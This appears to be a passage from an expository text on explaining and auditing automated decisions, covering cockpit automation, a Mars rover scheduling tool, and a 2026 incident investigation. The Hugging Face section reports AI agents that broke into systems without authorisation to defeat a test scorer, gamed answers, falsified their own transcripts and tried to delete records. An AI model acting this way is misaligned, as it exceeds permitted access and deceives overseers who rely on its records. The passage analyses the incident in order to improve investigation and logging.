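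Whether an explanation tells people something they did not know seems to matter more than its length. In Winikoff's experiment, long explanations did worse than short ones, but the long ones were sentences listing facts, several of which the reader already knew. Students in the vehicle task decided faster with the fuller display, which put a symbol exactly where they needed it to check a calculation. In another experiment from the review, a robot told its supervisor that it saw an obstacle and was turning. Adding that it turned "in order to avoid a collision" did not improve situation awareness, probably because everyone could guess that purpose.

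This also helps explain the conflicting results for experts and lay people, though the evidence is thin. Twelve of the 17 experiments used non-experts. Four used people the reviewers count as experts, but in two of those four they were ordinary car drivers. Experts can work out many reasons for themselves, so an explanation that helps a student may be redundant for them. They also have their own preferences, which give them grounds to disagree. But the experiments with experts used different tasks from those with students, and separating the effect of expertise from that of the task would require giving both groups the same task.

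For supervision, the most important difference among these experiments is whether the system was correct or faulty. Winikoff's participants saw only sensible actions, and the MAHALO controllers got no deliberately wrong advice, so the natural measures for both were trust, preference and agreement. The vehicle task included wrong advice, and the additional information helped people reject some of it. This is probably the best evidence in this group that showing operators a system's reasoning can improve their decisions.

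Even so, the students had everything they needed on one screen, where they could compare the system's chart with the map and find the condition it had missed. The network operator's display does not show that the match was cancelled, so she has to know this from elsewhere. She gets no reminder to check the forecast and is not told afterwards whether she was right.

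## Observations of deployed systems and investigations of incidents

Field studies cover trained staff who have worked with a system for months or years and face real consequences if they misread it. They also uncover problems that nobody thought to include in an experiment. But they usually lack a comparison group. If the network company gave its operators a panel of explanations and they then made fewer bad overrides, the cause might be the panel, a quiet month or a new version of the controller.

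### Pilots and the flight management system

In the 1980s, airlines introduced "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replaced many of the dials. Their flight management system can fly a whole route using targets the pilots enter in advance. Wiener (1989) studied crews of one such aircraft, the Boeing 757, at two US airlines over three years. The pilots were generally enthusiastic, but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. About 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

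Most of these surprises were not malfunctions. Wiener wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the equipment was highly reliable and worked "as advertised". He summed up pilots' most common questions about it as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" These match the three levels of the SAT displays.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put Wiener's two statements to pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 67 per cent were still surprised by the automation and 45 per cent did not understand some of its modes. The survey had gone to 887 pilots, and those who had run into trouble may have been keener to answer, so both figures could be too high. Pilots who had already flown another glass cockpit reported fewer problems:

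| Earlier glass-cockpit experience | Still surprised | Do not understand some modes |
|---|---|---|
| None (104 pilots) | 72% | 54% |
| Some (19 pilots) | 42% | 11% |

This is the closest thing to a comparison group in the survey, but 11 per cent of 19 is only two pilots. It also compares levels of familiarity, so it cannot show what effect an explanation would have had.

In one of the incidents that pilots described, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did not change the cruise altitude in the flight computer. When the aircraft should have started down, it stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while the pilots tried to find out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to return to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

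The pilots were asking a contrastive question, why the aircraft was staying level instead of descending, and the answer was a single number. Nothing in the system was learned from data. The reason existed and was easy to compute, since software could have compared the stored altitude with the actual one and displayed the mismatch. Explicit goals make an explanation possible, but designers still have to build a display that shows it to the operators.

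In 28 other reports, the system had switched modes without a command from the pilots. For example, it stops holding a chosen rate of descent if the airspeed moves too far from its target, and the rate can then change dramatically. In ten reports, pilots had lost track of which target was in force. An altitude selected on one panel overrides a descent programmed in the computer, so an aircraft can fly past its descent point because of a setting that the pilot has forgotten. The network operator would have the same problem if a colleague's temporary limit overrode her intent.

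Another 54 reports came from attempts to enter data that the computer rejected. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right format.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 during 15 simulator sessions. The crews soon mastered the standard procedures, but gaps in their understanding appeared as the scenarios became harder. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles do during a normal take-off but be unable to apply this to an aborted one. The instructors often paused the simulation to ask questions, and the answers showed whether a pilot understood the system or was just following set steps. Ordinary flights have no such pauses, so a crew can follow those steps for years without noticing these gaps.

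Sarter and Woods mainly blamed the surprises on weak feedback and pilots' incomplete or mistaken mental models. All the necessary data might be available in the cockpit, but pilots had to find it on several displays and combine it, often during a busy climb or descent. Wiener calls this "clumsy automation", which reduces workload when it is already low and adds to it when it is high. The system's flexibility made matters worse, because pilots relied on the few methods they knew and had little reason to learn the others. Sarter and Woods recommended displays that combine the system's past behaviour, current settings and their future implications, and training that continues after the first course. The recommendation fits the incidents well, but a survey and a set of observations cannot establish that such displays would reduce surprises.

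Surveys also miss pilots who misunderstand the automation but are not puzzled by it. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19 to 86 per cent across the events. A pilot who is confident in a wrong explanation would probably not ask the system for another. This is a reason for systems to volunteer explanations in the few situations where people tend to be mistaken, and to wait for the operator to ask in the rest.

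### Why the Mars rover's schedule left something out

Before NASA's Perseverance rover, rover teams mostly built each schedule by hand. For Perseverance, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed scheduling software and a companion tool, Crosscheck, that explains the software's results. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes both tools.

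Planners give the scheduler a list of activities, all of which they consider mandatory. If the schedule omits one, they want to know why and what they could change to include it. They can usually spot a misplaced activity by looking at the schedule, but when an activity is missing, the schedule has nothing for them to inspect.

The scheduler takes activities in order of priority, places each one, and never moves it afterwards. Engineers chose this simple method because the rover's computer, which will eventually run the same algorithm, is several thousand times slower than a laptop. The simplicity also makes the scheduler's decisions easier to explain, because an activity that does not fit was blocked at an identifiable step.

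Crosscheck first finds the earliest step after which the missing activity no longer fits, by running the scheduler again on shorter lists. If the activity is 40th in order, the software tries it after only the first 20 or so. The result shows which half of the list contains the obstacle. Each run halves the range, so the search takes about six runs.

It then looks for the constraints that conflict. Suppose the activity has three:

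| Constraint | Possible start times |
|---|---|
| Planner's allowed window | 9:00 to 10:00 |
| An earlier activity must finish first | From 10:45 |
| The robotic arm must be free | 9:30 to 11:00 |

Each constraint can be satisfied alone, so Crosscheck tests them in pairs. The arm has times in common with both the window and the earlier activity, but the window and the earlier activity have none in common with each other. Crosscheck reports that pair and leaves out the arm. If every pair had been compatible, it would have tested groups of three. In the worst case the number of combinations doubles with every added constraint, but in realistic plans the engineers never found a conflict that involved more than three constraints.

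The planner can now widen the window or try to finish the earlier activity sooner. Other failures need a different remedy. One sample activity required the rover's drill to be stowed, but no earlier activity stowed it, so the planner would have to add an activity to do so.

Energy shortages are harder to explain because no single activity causes them. Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen time, largest first. In one sample list, heating the rover's mobility system used about 836 kilojoules and heating its arm about 583, far more than the other entries. The scheduler had added this heating, so a planner who looked only at her own activities would have missed the largest uses of energy. If the battery was full at noon, the morning's activities did not contribute to an afternoon shortage, but the list still included them, which could mislead planners. Agrawal and colleagues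 planned to remove such entries.

These explanations are faithful for the same reason as MYCIN's, but Crosscheck does not need a complete log. The scheduler produces the same result from the same list, so the tool can recreate any step by running the scheduler again. The explanation stops at the first obstacle, and removing that obstacle may reveal another further down the list.

The evidence of use comes from weekly test sessions before the landing in February 2021, in which planners built plans, ran the scheduler and used Crosscheck to diagnose failures. Agrawal and colleagues report that the feedback was positive and that planners could usually tell from the short notes on a failed activity what had to change. Some terms confused people without a background in scheduling, such as "valid intervals", the periods in which a constraint holds, and new users would need training. The testers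 were the intended users working on realistic plans, which is better than a trial with students. But the developers collected the feedback themselves, gave no figures, and did not compare planners with and without the tool.

The engineers also intended to use Crosscheck once the rover began scheduling its own activities. Activities on Mars may take more or less time than predicted, so planners would first need the actual durations to work out why the rover skipped one. An earlier JPL project addressed the same need for remotely operated vehicles. Tech Briefs reported in January 2012 that a study had found operators made command errors because missing context left them unsure how to interpret the data they received. Errors increased as engineers switched on more autonomous functions. JPL proposed keeping the sensor readings behind each behaviour so that an operator could request them.

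### Reconstructing the motives behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, although nobody had asked them to. Investigators then had to work out from records why the agents had done it, as they would after any serious failure of an autonomous system.

Hugging Face's records listed the agents' actions but not the reasons for them. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI identified the model and gave a first account of the motive. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's data sets for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, and had no malicious intent.

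A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion about what the agents were looking for. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

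METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution, and METR cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the test's targets had none. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to also check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face to look for records that would show how to get past this check.

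OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. An investigator who knew the real scoring rules and had only a log of actions would therefore have found the attack pointless or inferred the wrong goal. Methods that ascribe intentions from behaviour, such as policy graphs, would have the same difficulty, because the agents' choice made sense only given a false belief. METR found that belief in the messages and written reasoning.

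The two accounts imply different ways to prevent such incidents. If the agents were trying to get the answers, hiding the answers better would have removed their reason to act. On METR's account, they already had the answers, so hiding the answers on Hugging Face would have changed little, but a clear statement of how the scorer worked might have helped. OpenAI called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which does not settle the question because it describes what was wrong with the actions but not why the agents took them.

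The agents may also have had more than one motive. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. According to METR, they recognised that this was outside their tasks, but thought it would help the shared research and were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent that coordinated many others also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be involved in running the test. METR could not determine where this idea came from.

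### How far the records could be trusted

METR wrote only that the attack "seemed" to have this motive. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and estimated that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the share of activity recorded was a little over 90 per cent.

The accuracy of the records was a bigger concern, because the agents had tried to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but a skilful falsification would be harder to find. The agents also tried to delete messages from the board. METR saw no attempt succeed, but OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access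 to the system that held it.

The written reasoning is probably better evidence here than it was in the cue tests. These agents showed little interest in disguising it, even while planning to falsify their recorded actions, and some seemed to assume that nobody would read it. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer and did not mention deceiving people. Their messages to other agents are some independent evidence of their aims, since an agent that misstated its aims would have had trouble getting useful help.

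METR's account of the attackers' motives may be too charitable, because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. About 5 per cent of the attackers were instances of the same model. METR reports that the model made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's software an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators.

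METR also could not test its conclusion by experiment. The obvious test would be to tell a fresh set of agents that the scorer ignores transcripts, and see whether they still attack. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the activity after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it limited the investigators to studying the existing record, and they would have learned more by varying the conditions.

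METR could not determine from the records why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It suspects that an outside process ended them, so what they would have submitted is unknown. The investigation's agreed scope excluded other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. In Malle's terms, this training would be part of the causal history of the agents' reasons, but the transcripts of a single week cannot confirm that. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to examine whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions.

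Outsiders have less evidence than METR did. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, could redact non-public information, and limited METR to quoting thirty extracts of reasoning verbatim and paraphrasing the rest. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Readers still have to rely on METR's account of the tone and context of most of the reasoning.

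### What to record when the system decides

Suppose that on the evening the controller moved the video, emergency calls also failed, and an investigator arrives a week later. The cases above suggest what she would need:

| Record made at 6:40 | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the controller received them, with times | Forecast load of 90 per cent for the usual route | She cannot tell a bad choice from a sensible choice based on a false input. |
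| Targets in force, and who or what set them | Voice delay under 30 milliseconds, set by the operator | She may blame the controller for following a forgotten setting, as pilots did with the altitude panel. |
| Version of the controller and its settings | The version trained the night before | She may test a controller that behaves differently. |
| Options compared, and what ruled each one out | Reserve link rejected because of cost | Any answer to "why not the reserve link?" may be an invention. |
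| Messages from other programs | A request from the maintenance software to empty the link | She will look inside the controller for a reason that came from elsewhere. |
| Commands sent, and what the equipment did | Video moved at 6:40 and 12 seconds | She cannot check the controller's account against events. |

Engineers can recompute some of the items in the table instead of storing them. If the controller always gives the same output for the same inputs, as the rover's scheduler does, they can store the inputs and the version and work out the comparison of routes from them later. The investigator could also rerun the decision with a different forecast. But a language model usually generates text partly at random and may produce different reasoning on a second run, so the company has to save the reasoning from the original run. The company also has to keep the model in a form that investigators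 can run safely, which was not possible for METR.

Recording the time of each action is easier than reconstructing it later. The Hugging Face transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the order of events and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The log should be stored where the controller can add entries but cannot change or delete them. An ordinary network controller won't deliberately falsify its log, but a faulty one can overwrite it, and a language model with broad permissions may falsify it. For the same reason, the record of what happened should come from the routers, not from the controller's report of the commands it sent them.

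Repairs can also destroy evidence. Before the attack, agents had used an earlier message board. On 6 July, after an outage and a security investigation, OpenAI replaced the system that held this board, which erased every message on it. METR saw only one transcript from before that date. A network engineer who restarts a misbehaving controller to restore service may also erase evidence, so the restart procedure should begin by copying the controller's memory and logs.

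A complete log helps little during an incident if nobody looks at it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on the company's technical report, that OpenAI missed or did not act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. Somebody has to decide in advance which entries should alert the operator, such as those showing a controller acting outside its assigned links.

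The log should also record the operator's decisions and her reasons for them. If she moves the video back because she knows the football match has been cancelled, the controller's records will contain a forecast surge, an override and an evening without a surge. Unless she notes her reason at the time, the investigator cannot tell whether she had relevant information or was lucky, and the engineers will not learn that the controller needs a feed of cancelled events.
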